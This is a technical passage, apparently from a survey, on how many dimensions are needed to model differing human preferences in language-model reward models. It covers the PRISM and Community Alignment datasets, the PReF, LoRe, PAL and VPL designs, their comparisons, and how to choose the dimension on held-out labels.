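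If we draw each label as a line from an annotator to a pair, the four labels form a closed loop. One feature can fail to fit a set of labels only if the set contains a loop. Without a loop, a developer can start from any annotator and set the signs one at a time without contradiction. With 1,000 annotators and 500 pairs, there can be up to 1,499 labels without a loop, and one feature fits them all even if the annotators chose at random.

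More generally, if no pair has more than d annotators, d features are enough. We can choose the annotators' weights so that any d of the weight vectors are linearly independent. The feature difference for each pair then has to satisfy at most d linear equations in d unknowns, which always have a solution. The same holds if no annotator has labelled more than d pairs. So if each pair has at most ten annotators, ten dimensions are enough, even if the complete table would need hundreds.

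The number of dimensions needed also depends on what annotators are asked. If they only pick their favourite of four responses to a single prompt, the ideal-point model never needs more than one dimension, because the responses can be placed at any distinct points on a line, with each annotator at the position of their favourite. Complete rankings of the same four responses can need three dimensions.

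### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public data sets record which annotator gave each label, and they differ most in how often people judged the same responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. In the table, a judgement is one person's verdict on one set of responses.

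| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgements | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Median judgements per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| What the annotator records | A score for each response | The favourite of four responses |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Source of the responses | 21 language models | One language model |

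PRISM's participants, who were born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn.

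Scoring four responses gives six pairwise labels but only three linearly independent feature differences, because the difference between responses B and C follows from how each differs from A. By this count, PRISM has at most about 29 independent differences per person. Some participants wrote nearly the same prompt. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed within such groups. But the software drew models at random, so these participants may not have seen the same responses.

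For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to generate 1,146 prompts in English, which professional translators put into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Annotators in five countries started with these prompts and then wrote their own. They also wrote every follow-up message, so the planned overlap between annotators covers only opening turns. The 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators account for at least 25,820 judgements, or 11% of the total. Choosing a favourite from four responses gives three pairwise labels, so a typical annotator supplies about 200 labels.

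The responses in Community Alignment differ by design, because a label reveals a taste only if the two responses differ in the relevant way. Ordinary sampling often produces four similar answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values, according to a GPT-4o judge. Asking a model to write all four at once and make them represent diverse values raised this to 60%. For the opening turns of Community Alignment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three responses this way and a fourth after being told to be brief.

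The instruction partly determined which differences people could express in these labels, which matters when estimating d from them. It may also be hard to distinguish a preference for brevity from a preference for whatever else sets the fourth response apart.

### Why one group added synthetic annotators

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn the features and the annotators' weights together from PRISM. Their method puts the labels in a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair, and takes its starting values from a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns shared by the rows. But only one annotator labeled each pair in PRISM, so no two rows overlap. If the blanks count as zero, the decomposition returns individual annotators in order of how many labels they gave, and contains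 no information about shared tastes.

The team therefore used language models as annotators and collected 50 synthetic preferences per prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed without overlap. That is right when every pair has free coordinates, but too strong when a fixed network computes the features from text. Labels on one pair can then provide information about other pairs, because two people who never saw the same responses may still have judged similar ones.

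A test by Eldagla and colleagues supports this. They planted an artificial preference in PRISM's response features and kept the number of labels per person unchanged. Their model's held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, without any overlap between annotators. Learning weaker preferences might still take more data.

Synthetic labels come from a language model imitating a person, so the number of dimensions in them may differ from the number in the preferences of PRISM's participants.

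### Placing one new annotator

The number of labels needed depends on what is already known. The easiest case is a new annotator judging responses whose positions a model has already learned. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) studies this case in the ideal-point model. It assumes that the positions are known and in general position, that the annotator makes no errors, and that all rankings the positions allow are equally likely.

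Their algorithm takes the responses in random order and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers don't already determine its outcome. Each answer places the annotator on one side of a boundary, so the region where the annotator could be shrinks quickly. After k responses, the chance that a given comparison with the next one is still undetermined is at most proportional to d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the average number of requests at that step is at most proportional to d/k. Summed over m responses, the total is at most proportional to d log m.

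No method can do much better. Each answer at best halves the set of rankings still possible, so identifying one of R(m, d) rankings takes at least log₂ R(m, d) answers. One hundred responses in a plane allow at most 12,092,026 rankings, so the minimum is 24 answers. The minimum rises to 100 in ten dimensions and 525 when the ranking is unrestricted. In simulations with 100 responses and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum.

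Random pairs are far less efficient if the goal is the exact ranking. With N = m(m−1)/2 possible pairs, Jamieson and Nowak show that q random ones determine the ranking with probability at most

C(q, d) / C(N, d),

where C(q, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from q. The reason is that at least d boundaries surround the annotator's region, and the sample must include all of them. For 100 responses and d = 2, even odds require about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs. For d = 10, they require about 4,620.

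A reward model rarely needs the exact ranking. Suppose a developer has labels for q random pairs and chooses the position nearest the origin among those that reproduce every label. At most d labels determine this choice, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. If the developer holds out one of q + 1 random labels, chosen at random, the model can mispredict that label only if the label is among the d or fewer that determine the choice for the full set. The expected error on a new pair is therefore at most d/(q + 1). For an expected accuracy of 90%, 19 random labels are enough when d = 2, and 99 when d = 10.

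*As you like it* (2018) similarly finds that locating an annotator to within a tenth of the radius of the space takes roughly 10d comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the responses come from a suitable Gaussian distribution.

These numbers assume that annotators never make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. Even then, if the features are known and scaled to have equal variance, the variance of a predicted reward difference is at least about 4d/q. Reducing the prediction's standard error to 0.5 therefore takes at least about 16d labels. With that error, a true preference probability of 73% could easily be estimated as 62% or 82%.

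| Goal for one new annotator, response features known | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ranking of 100 responses, chosen pairs, no errors | at least 24 | at least 100 |
| Exact ranking of 100 responses, random pairs, no errors, even odds of success | about 3,500 or more | about 4,620 or more |
| 90% accuracy on new pairs, random pairs, no errors | at most 19 | at most 99 |
| Standard error of 0.5 in a reward difference, Bradley–Terry noise | at least 32 | at least 160 |

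The last row assumes no regularisation. If annotators have similar weights, pulling a new person's weights towards the average reduces the number of labels needed.

Jamieson and Nowak also developed a version for annotators who make mistakes. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer helps only if the errors are independent, and a person may well repeat a mistake. Their version instead collects indirect votes between A and C by having the annotator compare each with other responses, such as B. If the annotator prefers A to B and B to C, that counts as a vote for A. With error rate e, the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 for 10% errors and 6.3 for 30%.

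They tried this on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds are. In two dimensions, the algorithm used labels for about 14.5% of the pairs, and its output disagreed with 31% of the human judgements. A placement fitted to all the similarity data disagreed with 23%. Most of the remaining error came from the judgements themselves or the two-dimensional model, so more labels would not have removed it.

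### Learning the space and the annotators together

Usually the developer also has to learn which features matter. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, analyse an ideal-point model in which each response already has W known features, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer. All annotators share one distance measure, which can stretch, shrink or combine these features, and each has their own ideal point. The distance measure has W(W + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point has W, so n annotators must supply on average at least

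W + W(W + 1)/(2n)

labels each. The second term shrinks as annotators join, because they share the cost of learning the distance measure, but everyone has to pay for their own ideal point.

Canal and colleagues show that well-chosen pairs can reach this minimum if each answer gives the exact difference in squared distance. For ordinary labels, which give only the direction of the preference, they prove that the total needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to W² + nW, up to logarithmic factors. The number of labels actually needed can be many times the minimum.

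If the distance measure uses only d combinations of the W features, the number of unknowns falls to about d(W + n), or d(1 + W/n) per annotator. The table gives these minimums for 1,000 annotators.

| Features supplied, W | Combinations used, d | Minimum labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.003 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.055 |
| 4,096 | 2 | about 10 |
| 4,096 | 10 | about 51 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | about 12,500 |

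The proof for the low-dimensional case requires the number of annotators to grow in proportion to W², which would mean millions of people for W = 4,096. Canal and colleagues believe that growth in proportion to W is enough.

They also tested the model on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, each described by three features. Learning one distance measure for everyone gave slightly better predictions than learning a separate one for each person when there were fewer than 20 labels per person, but separate measures did better with many more labels. So a shared measure is most useful when labels are scarce, even if people perceive the responses slightly differently.

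This setting requires assuming a small d. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, proved that if each annotator labels W or fewer pairs, even infinitely many annotators reveal nothing about an unrestricted distance measure. This holds even if every answer gives the exact difference in squared distance. Each new annotator adds at most W equations but also W unknown coordinates, which can be chosen to satisfy those equations under any distance measure.

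The theorem requires the responses to be in general position. Wang and colleagues found an exception when responses fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions. A developer can then learn the distance measure within one group from a few of the annotators' labels, and can combine the results across groups if the groups cover enough directions. These groups might correspond to topics, but whether a reward model's responses have this structure would need to be tested.

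With W = 4,096, the low-dimensional count requires at least about 7 labels from each of PRISM's 1,500 annotators for d = 2 and 37 for d = 10. PRISM has at most about 29 independent differences per person, which is too few for d = 10 even without label noise. At the same W, Community Alignment needs at least about 4 labels per annotator for d = 2 and 21 for d = 10, and its annotators typically supply about 200. That leaves some room for noise at d = 10, but not much, given the figure of 160 for placing one annotator. A ten-dimensional model might still predict well on PRISM, but it would be relying on regularisation to determine what the labels cannot.

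### Designing the collection

Someone collecting new labels can choose how much the pairs given to different annotators overlap. Suppose 1,000 annotators each label 50 pairs drawn at random from a pool. If every pair has free coordinates, a rank-d table with n rows for annotators and P columns for pairs has d(n + P − d) free numbers. The 50,000 labels have to determine all of them.

| Pairs in the pool | Annotators per pair | Pairs that two annotators share, on average | Free numbers, d = 2 | Free numbers, d = 10 |
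|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 101,996 | 509,900 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 3,996 | 19,900 |
| 100 | 500 | 25 | 2,196 | 10,900 |

The first design cannot determine even two dimensions without text features. The third determines the table well but covers only 100 pairs, which gives a network very little data for learning features that work on new responses. A mixture is safer. Each annotator might label 25 pairs from a shared pool of 500, so that every shared pair has 50 annotators, plus another 20 pairs from their own prompts or chosen for them.

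Each annotator's last five labels can repeat earlier pairs, with the order of the responses reversed, to measure label noise. Five repeats from each of 1,000 people are enough to estimate the average rate of self-contradiction to within about one percentage point, but too few to estimate any one annotator's rate well.

It is worth asking for a complete ranking of four or more responses on some of the shared prompts, because favourites alone cannot reveal cyclic profiles. The responses should also differ in several independent ways. If they differ only in length, the labels will support only one dimension, whatever else people care about.

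Pairs chosen for each annotator can save many labels. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain. If δ is a pair's feature difference, they look for the largest value of

δᵀH⁻¹δ, where H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) δ_s δ_sᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the pairs that the annotator has already labelled, p_s is the predicted probability of preferring the first response in pair s, and β sets the regularisation strength. The rule favours directions that earlier questions have not covered. In their experiments, 15 labels chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

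The rule can only select questions about tastes that the features already represent, so it will not reveal a missing dimension. To reveal one, the shared pool should include pairs on which annotators disagree with one another but each gives the same answer twice, a sign that the disagreement is stable.

Chosen pairs also don't represent the pairs a deployed model will face, and changing which pairs people see can change the order that a pooled score learns. Some of each annotator's pairs should therefore be picked at random and set aside before training to measure accuracy.

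## Reward models that give each annotator a position

A reward model for individuals has a shared part, which learns from everyone's labels, and a small personal part. To add a new person, a developer usually freezes the shared part and fits only the personal one. The personal part differs between designs, so "dimension" may mean different things in different papers.

### Signed weights on shared features

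The simplest design is the inner-product model with weights that can be positive or negative. Barreto and colleagues built it from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, by replacing the last layer with one that has d outputs, one per feature. Gradient descent then adjusts the features and the annotators' weights together. For a new person, they keep the network fixed and fit only d weights by ordinary logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

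Learning the features and weights together is a non-convex optimisation problem. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same formula in their PReF method, and found that its accuracy varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Starting from a singular value decomposition of the label table and penalising large weights made the results more consistent. Their main data set has 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers. A language model played each user and supplied 100 labels per user. On PRISM with synthetic labels added, using more than six features improved the results little.

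A model for individuals must also work for people outside the training data. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training labels and its loss in the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound stays above zero however many labels each one gives, because those annotators are only a sample. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person. But that total excludes the labels used to find each person's position, which must all come from that person, so the result doesn't show how best to collect data.

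### Weights that sum to one

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call the shared features basis reward functions and restrict the weights:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_id R_d(x, y), with every w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1.

Bose and colleagues' method, low-rank reward modelling, takes 4,096 numbers per response from a frozen reward model. It learns only each annotator's weights and a linear map from these numbers to the d basis rewards. With ten basis rewards and 643 annotators, it has 47,390 trainable numbers. They chose d from values between 2 and 50 by cross-validation. They fit a new person's weights by maximising the likelihood of that person's labels under the same restrictions.

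Each person's reward is then a weighted average of the basis functions. If every basis function scores one response above another, every person the model can represent prefers that response. With d = 1, everyone has a weight of 1 and the model is a pooled score. If the weights only have to be non-negative, a model with d = 1 can represent differences in how consistently people choose, but not opposite preferences. Signed weights, such as 1 and −1, can represent opposite preferences. This is why the one-feature model by Eldagla and colleagues did so much better once its weights could take either sign.

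Requiring each annotator's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one adds at most one basis function during training. The annotators' signed weight vectors are points in d-dimensional space, and a large enough simplex with d + 1 corners contains them all. Each corner is itself a set of weights, so it defines a basis function, and every annotator is a weighted average of the corners. With only d basis functions, weights that sum to one leave each annotator just d − 1 free numbers.

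The restriction matters more for a new person, because the basis functions can no longer change. Suppose two basis functions match the two original hiccup annotators, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 1, 3, 2 for responses A, B and C. The third annotator ranks them A, C, B. Both basis functions put B above C, so no weighted average can put C above B. Without the restriction, weights of 0 and −1 give the third annotator's ranking by reversing the second function. If the third annotator had been in the training data, two basis functions would have been enough even with the restriction. For example, basis functions with rewards of 4, 0, 1 and 0, 3, 1 give the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A, and their average gives A, B, C.

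*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses LoRe's design but allows negative weights, so it can represent people who dislike what others value. Signed weights can also be larger for someone who chooses more consistently. Weights that must sum to one can't represent this consistency unless the basis functions themselves produce larger reward differences.

### Different features, identical rewards

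An invertible change of basis leaves every reward unchanged when weights can be positive or negative. The table shows such a change for the features that copy the two original hiccup annotators' rankings. The second version's features are half the sum and half the difference of the first version's features.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Features of A | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Features of B | (2, 3) | (2.5, −0.5) |
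| Features of C | (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Weights of annotator 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Weights of annotator 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

The first version looks like two unrelated tastes, while the second looks like one taste that both people share and another on which they are opposed. Both versions give the same rewards, so labels cannot determine which is right, however many are collected.

Penalising squared weights doesn't determine a unique set of features and weights, because rotating both together leaves the penalty and the rewards unchanged. It doesn't fix their scale either unless the features are also limited, because halving the weights and doubling the features lowers the penalty without changing any reward. LoRe's restrictions rule out many changes of basis but still leave infinitely many, because a developer can always move the basis functions further apart and adjust the weights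 to compensate.

Shenfeld and colleagues sorted the dimensions of their reward model by PCA, which uses variance to pick one basis. They then had GPT-4 look at the responses that scored highest and lowest on each dimension, and it suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". A recognisable label like this is evidence that the features can express formality, but it doesn't show that people weigh formality separately from everything else.

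### Ideal points between prototypes

PAL, the ideal-point design by Chen and colleagues, starts from K shared points called prototypes. Annotator i's ideal point is a weighted average of them,

v_i = Σ_k w_ik p_k, with w_ik ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_ik = 1,

and the reward is −‖f(x, y) − f(v_i)‖², where f is a small neural network. Training starts from random prototypes and weights and adjusts them together with f. For a new person, only the weights change. Before that person has given any labels, the model can use the average of the existing annotators.

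PAL therefore has two sizes, the number of prototypes, K, and the width of the space that f maps into. Bose and colleagues used a width of 512 and values of K between 2 and 50. The model describes each person with only K − 1 free numbers, so K limits how people can differ, even in a space of 512 dimensions. This fits Chen and colleagues' tests with simulated personas, where changing the width from 4 to 64 had little effect, but accuracy rose to 100% as K approached the true number of personas, given enough labels.

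If f is linear, PAL is a special case of LoRe's formula. Write z for the response's position, and v and p_k for the positions of the annotator and the prototypes after the linear map. Because the weights sum to one,

−‖z − v‖² = Σ_k w_k (−‖z − p_k‖²) + a term that does not depend on z.

Each prototype acts as a basis reward function that scores how close a response is to it. If f is non-linear, the possible positions can form a curved surface. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt and an inner product replaces the distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is always a special case of LoRe.

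With K = 1, all annotators have the same ideal point, so PAL becomes a pooled score. On TL;DR, a data set of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was between 59% and 60% whether K was 1, 5 or 10. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement, because the annotators followed strict instructions and the collectors kept only annotators who agreed with the collectors often enough.

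### A vector inferred from a person's labels

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, don't store weights for each annotator. Their method, VPL, has an encoder network that reads a set of labels from one person and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector z. A second network computes the reward r(x, y, z). Training maximises

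E_z[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution, p is a fixed one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart they are. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second discourages the encoder from packing too much detail into z. A new person needs no fitting at all, because the encoder turns their labels into a distribution directly.

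The theorem about min{n, m−1} dimensions does not apply to this design, because the reward need not be linear in z. In principle, a single latent dimension can represent any number of annotators. Annotator 1 could have z = 1, annotator 2 could have z = 2, and so on, with the network computing a separate reward function for each whole number. The random variation in z and the KL penalty make such fine distinctions hard to learn. Still, the latent width, which was 512 in Bose and colleagues' runs, is weak evidence of how many ways people differ.

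Poddar and colleagues also found that the scale of the rewards varied widely with z, which made it hard to train one system for everyone. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that response to others in the data. This average is the person's predicted Borda count, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

### Principal components of response differences

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses no annotator identities in training. Luo, Yang and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 labelled pairs, as Kalra and colleagues did for robot trajectories. This gave 2,048 components for one model and 4,096 for another, and they used the 100 with the most variance for each.

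To adapt to a new person, they compute each component's average logistic loss L_j on 5 or 15 of that person's labels and set

k_j = exp(−L_j) / Σ_l exp(−L_l).

These weights are positive, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues note that both directions of each component need to be considered. A component that predicts every label correctly and with certainty has a loss of 0, and one that gives no information has a loss of ln 2, so the formula gives the first only twice the weight of the second. Components that are confidently wrong get much less weight than either.

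Luo and colleagues justify PCA with an approximation in which the best reward direction is a principal component. This step fails because they assume that the differences average to zero, which makes their penalised likelihood highest when all the weights are zero. As with the robot trajectories, the components may or may not match people's tastes.

They tested the method on five categories of preference, such as humour and scientific rigour, treating each category as a new user with five labels. With a small base model, average accuracy rose from 71% for a single trained score to 90%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85%, so most of this gain came from reweighting many directions rather than from using PCA to choose them. With a larger base model, the single score reached 84%, PCA reached 93%, and the better kind of random direction reached 88%.

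The table summarises how the designs represent a person.

| Design | What represents a person | Size used | How a new person is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Signed weights | 32 features in most comparisons | Logistic regression |
| PReF | Signed weights | Little gain beyond 6 on PRISM with synthetic labels | Penalised logistic regression on chosen pairs |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to one | 2 to 50 basis functions | Maximum likelihood under the same restrictions |
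| PAL | A weighted average of prototypes | 1 to 10 prototypes on TL;DR | Maximum likelihood or a similar loss, weights only |
| VPL | A latent vector | 512 numbers in Bose and colleagues' runs | One pass through the encoder |
| Principal components | Positive weights that sum to one | 100 components | A formula based on each component's loss |

### Head-to-head comparisons

Bose and colleagues compared four designs on the same frozen features. The table gives held-out accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

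| Data | People | Labels per new person | Pooled score | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated people suit LoRe particularly well because they have exactly the form it assumes. Bose and colleagues created each one by drawing non-negative weights that sum to one and applying them to the scores of ten existing reward models. On TL;DR, LoRe leads the pooled score by 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of about one point across random splits of the data.

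LoRe's largest lead on real people is on PRISM. Its accuracy there was 71.0% both for people in the training data and for new people, which is surprising because four labels are very few for estimating someone's weights on several basis functions. PAL scored 70.8% on people it had trained on but only 59.0% on new ones. LoRe might simply have learned a better score for everyone. Giving each person somebody else's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did with their own model, would show how much of the gain is personal. LoRe's figures also need extra caution because its released code contained a fault.

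Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, VPL and PAL on their data set of 84 users simulated by language models. They measured how often a user preferred the personalised response to an ordinary one.

| Labels from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF with five labels but stopped improving after ten. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL improved little with more labels, and that its latent vectors hardly changed. Logistic regression can keep improving until it reaches the limit of what the features can express.

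The same team tested PReF on 28 real volunteers. Each volunteer first made 15 choices, from which PReF learned their weights, and then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's answer and a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). PReF's features came from simulated users, so this result may mean that some simulated tastes carry over to real people. But the study did not test answers personalised for someone else, so the volunteers could have preferred the personalised versions because of changes that most people would like.

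Barreto and colleagues simulated people by giving each one a like or dislike for each of 13 measurable features, such as length or the number of adverbs. With ten labels from each new person, their model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the ten labels in their prompts. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model didn't improve its predictions. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without annotator identities miss the differences between people. Another possible explanation is that a last layer has far too many weights to fit to ten labels. Luo and colleagues also used features learned without identities, but fit only 100 weights and got large gains from five labels.

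The reward-feature model scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5% on four simulated users built from UltraFeedback's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The pooled score reached 53.5% in Poddar and colleagues' own test. They had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary data.

Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of human annotators, which brings in real preferences indirectly because those models were trained on human labels. They kept only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. In most cases, their design matched or beat both the pooled score and the refitted last layer.

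In each of these comparisons, the team's own design performed best or roughly tied for best, and the simulated people's tastes often had the form that the design assumes. The comparisons show that the methods can recover such tastes from few labels, but they are weak evidence about which form real people's tastes take.

### Inferring a reward from examples in context

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can also adapt to a person from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simplified one. Let δ_l be the feature difference in a person's l-th pair, and let s_l be +1 or −1 depending on which response they chose. The model represents the person by the average

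u = (1/N) Σ_l s_l δ_l

and predicts a choice on a new pair δ with probability σ(uᵀUδ). Training learns the matrix U, which is the same for everyone.

Sun and colleagues proved that for some people this prediction stays wrong no matter how many labels they give. For example, with a single feature whose difference is always +1 or −1, a person with weight θ has an average u of tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.91 for θ = 3. If U gives the correct weight for the first person, it gives the second person a weight of 1.96 instead of 3, so the model predicts a probability of 88% instead of 95%. With several features, the weights can also point in the wrong direction, which can make the model predict the wrong winner.

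This limit comes from decoding the average with one fixed matrix, although they describe it as a fundamental limit of binary labels. Logistic regression on the same labels recovers the weights as the number of labels grows, provided the features are known and vary in every direction.

They propose recording how long people take to decide. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the reward difference. They take these averages over several people with the same tastes. On synthetic data, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 69% to 88%, but lowered it for familiar kinds from 93% to 91%.

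They also used data from 42 real participants choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 examples in context, accuracy for a new group rose from 63% to 71%. Food options are quick to take in, but with chatbot responses, the time people take to choose would also depend on how long each response takes to read.

### Passing individual rewards to a voting rule

A system that must give everyone the same answer can still use a reward model for each person. In Freedman's method, a language model proposes several responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking, so differences in scale between people don't affect the result. The developer can also choose the voting rule, whereas a pooled score uses the Borda count by default.

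Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six dimensions were moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire, such as care, loyalty and purity, so the model did not have to learn them. After about 20 comparisons per person, the fitted rewards ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of new responses correctly.

Each jury of 30 voted on three questions under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules most often picked the same response in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose one response, while the Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts pairwise majority wins, most often chose another. The choice of rule therefore still matters when personal rewards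 are accurate, and it seems to matter most when people differ most.

More dimensions also make it harder for a jury to be representative. Freedman cites a bound on the average distance between the tastes of a random jury and those of the population. For n jurors and d dimensions, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(d−1)). With six dimensions, halving it takes about 32 times as many jurors.

Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors as values change and fitting their weights on the same frozen basis. This takes much less work than retraining, but it can capture only changes that the basis can express, so it would miss a new concern that none of the d functions measures.

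## Choosing the number of dimensions on held-out labels

A developer with new data can choose the smallest d beyond which held-out accuracy stops improving. To find it, the developer splits the data by prompt, fits a pooled score as a baseline and then raises d. Higher accuracy at a larger d does not prove that the extra dimensions describe individual people. The developer should therefore also test the model with the annotator-specific terms removed and with them swapped between people, and add a known preference to the data to check that the method can find it.

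### Splitting by prompt and by person

If the same response appears in both training and test pairs, a model can do well by memorizing that the response usually wins. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts with all their responses in their artificial data, and whole conversation turns in the real data. Holding out whole conversations is safer still, because a later turn usually includes the text of earlier ones.

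A model meant for new people also needs to be tested on people who took no part in training. Shenfeld and colleagues split both people and prompts into training and test groups, which gives four sets of labels.

| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training people | Fit the features and weights | Choose d and the regularisation |
| New people | Fit their weights | Measure final accuracy |

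Accuracy can differ a lot between the people a model was trained on and new people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* compares several methods on simulated people with very diverse tastes. PReF predicted 94.4% of the choices of people it had trained on, but only 81.1% of the choices of new people with nine labels each. The pooled score predicted about 90% for both groups, so a developer who compared the two methods only on the training people would have chosen PReF, which was worse for new people.

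### Raising d from a pooled baseline

The pooled score should use the same features and training labels as the larger models, because a ready-made reward model is too weak a baseline. In one test on PRISM by Eldagla and colleagues, the ready-made model predicted 59.0% of held-out labels, while a new score that was the same for everyone predicted 63.3%. If a personalised model had been compared only with the ready-made one, that 4.3-point difference would have looked like a benefit of personalisation.

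Differences in the loss function can mislead in the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* proposes VRF, which describes each person by a probability distribution and converts it into weights that sum to one. On PRISM, VRF's accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for the pooled score. But VRF also uses a modified loss, which lowers the model's confidence when the basis functions disagree about a pair. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, VRF's accuracy fell to 58.2%, so its lead does not show that personal weights help.

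The sweep should include d = 1 and d = 2. VRF's sweep started at 4 and Bose and colleagues' at 2, so neither shows what the first dimension adds. The developer should tune the regularisation separately at each d, because a penalty that suits two weights per person may be too light for 20. Eldagla and colleagues tuned theirs once, at d = 8, and reused it at the other values. They penalise the size of each person's resulting reward direction instead of the individual weights, so the penalty means the same at every d, but the best strength could still change. Separate tuning would have taken little time, since one fit took about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

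Random starting values can affect accuracy more than the settings under comparison. In the same study, changing the starting values shifted validation accuracy by about three percentage points, while switching between neighbouring penalties shifted it by about 0.1. The team therefore started every configuration from the same values. Stopping training too early also creates false differences between runs. After 1,500 training steps, the shared reward directions from ten runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, as if there were several solutions. After 10,000 steps, the similarity was 0.9999.

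Small differences in accuracy between values of d are often due to chance. If two equally accurate models predict different winners on a share q of n test labels, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(q/n). With 9,010 test labels and q = 10%, that is 0.33 percentage points. Labels from the same person are correlated, so repeatedly resampling people gives a more realistic standard error. A sensible rule is to take the smallest d whose validation accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

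Log loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the recorded labels, can reveal overconfidence, which accuracy does not measure. The pooled score in the VRF study predicted 60% of PRISM labels correctly, but its log loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Assigning every predicted winner a probability of 60% would have given a log loss of 0.673, so the model was overconfident. VRF's log loss was 0.635. However, a developer can reduce overconfidence without adding dimensions by dividing all rewards by a constant chosen on the validation set. Doing this at every d makes the comparison fairer.

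### Removing and swapping the personal terms

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, splits each annotator's weights into a shared part and a personal one:

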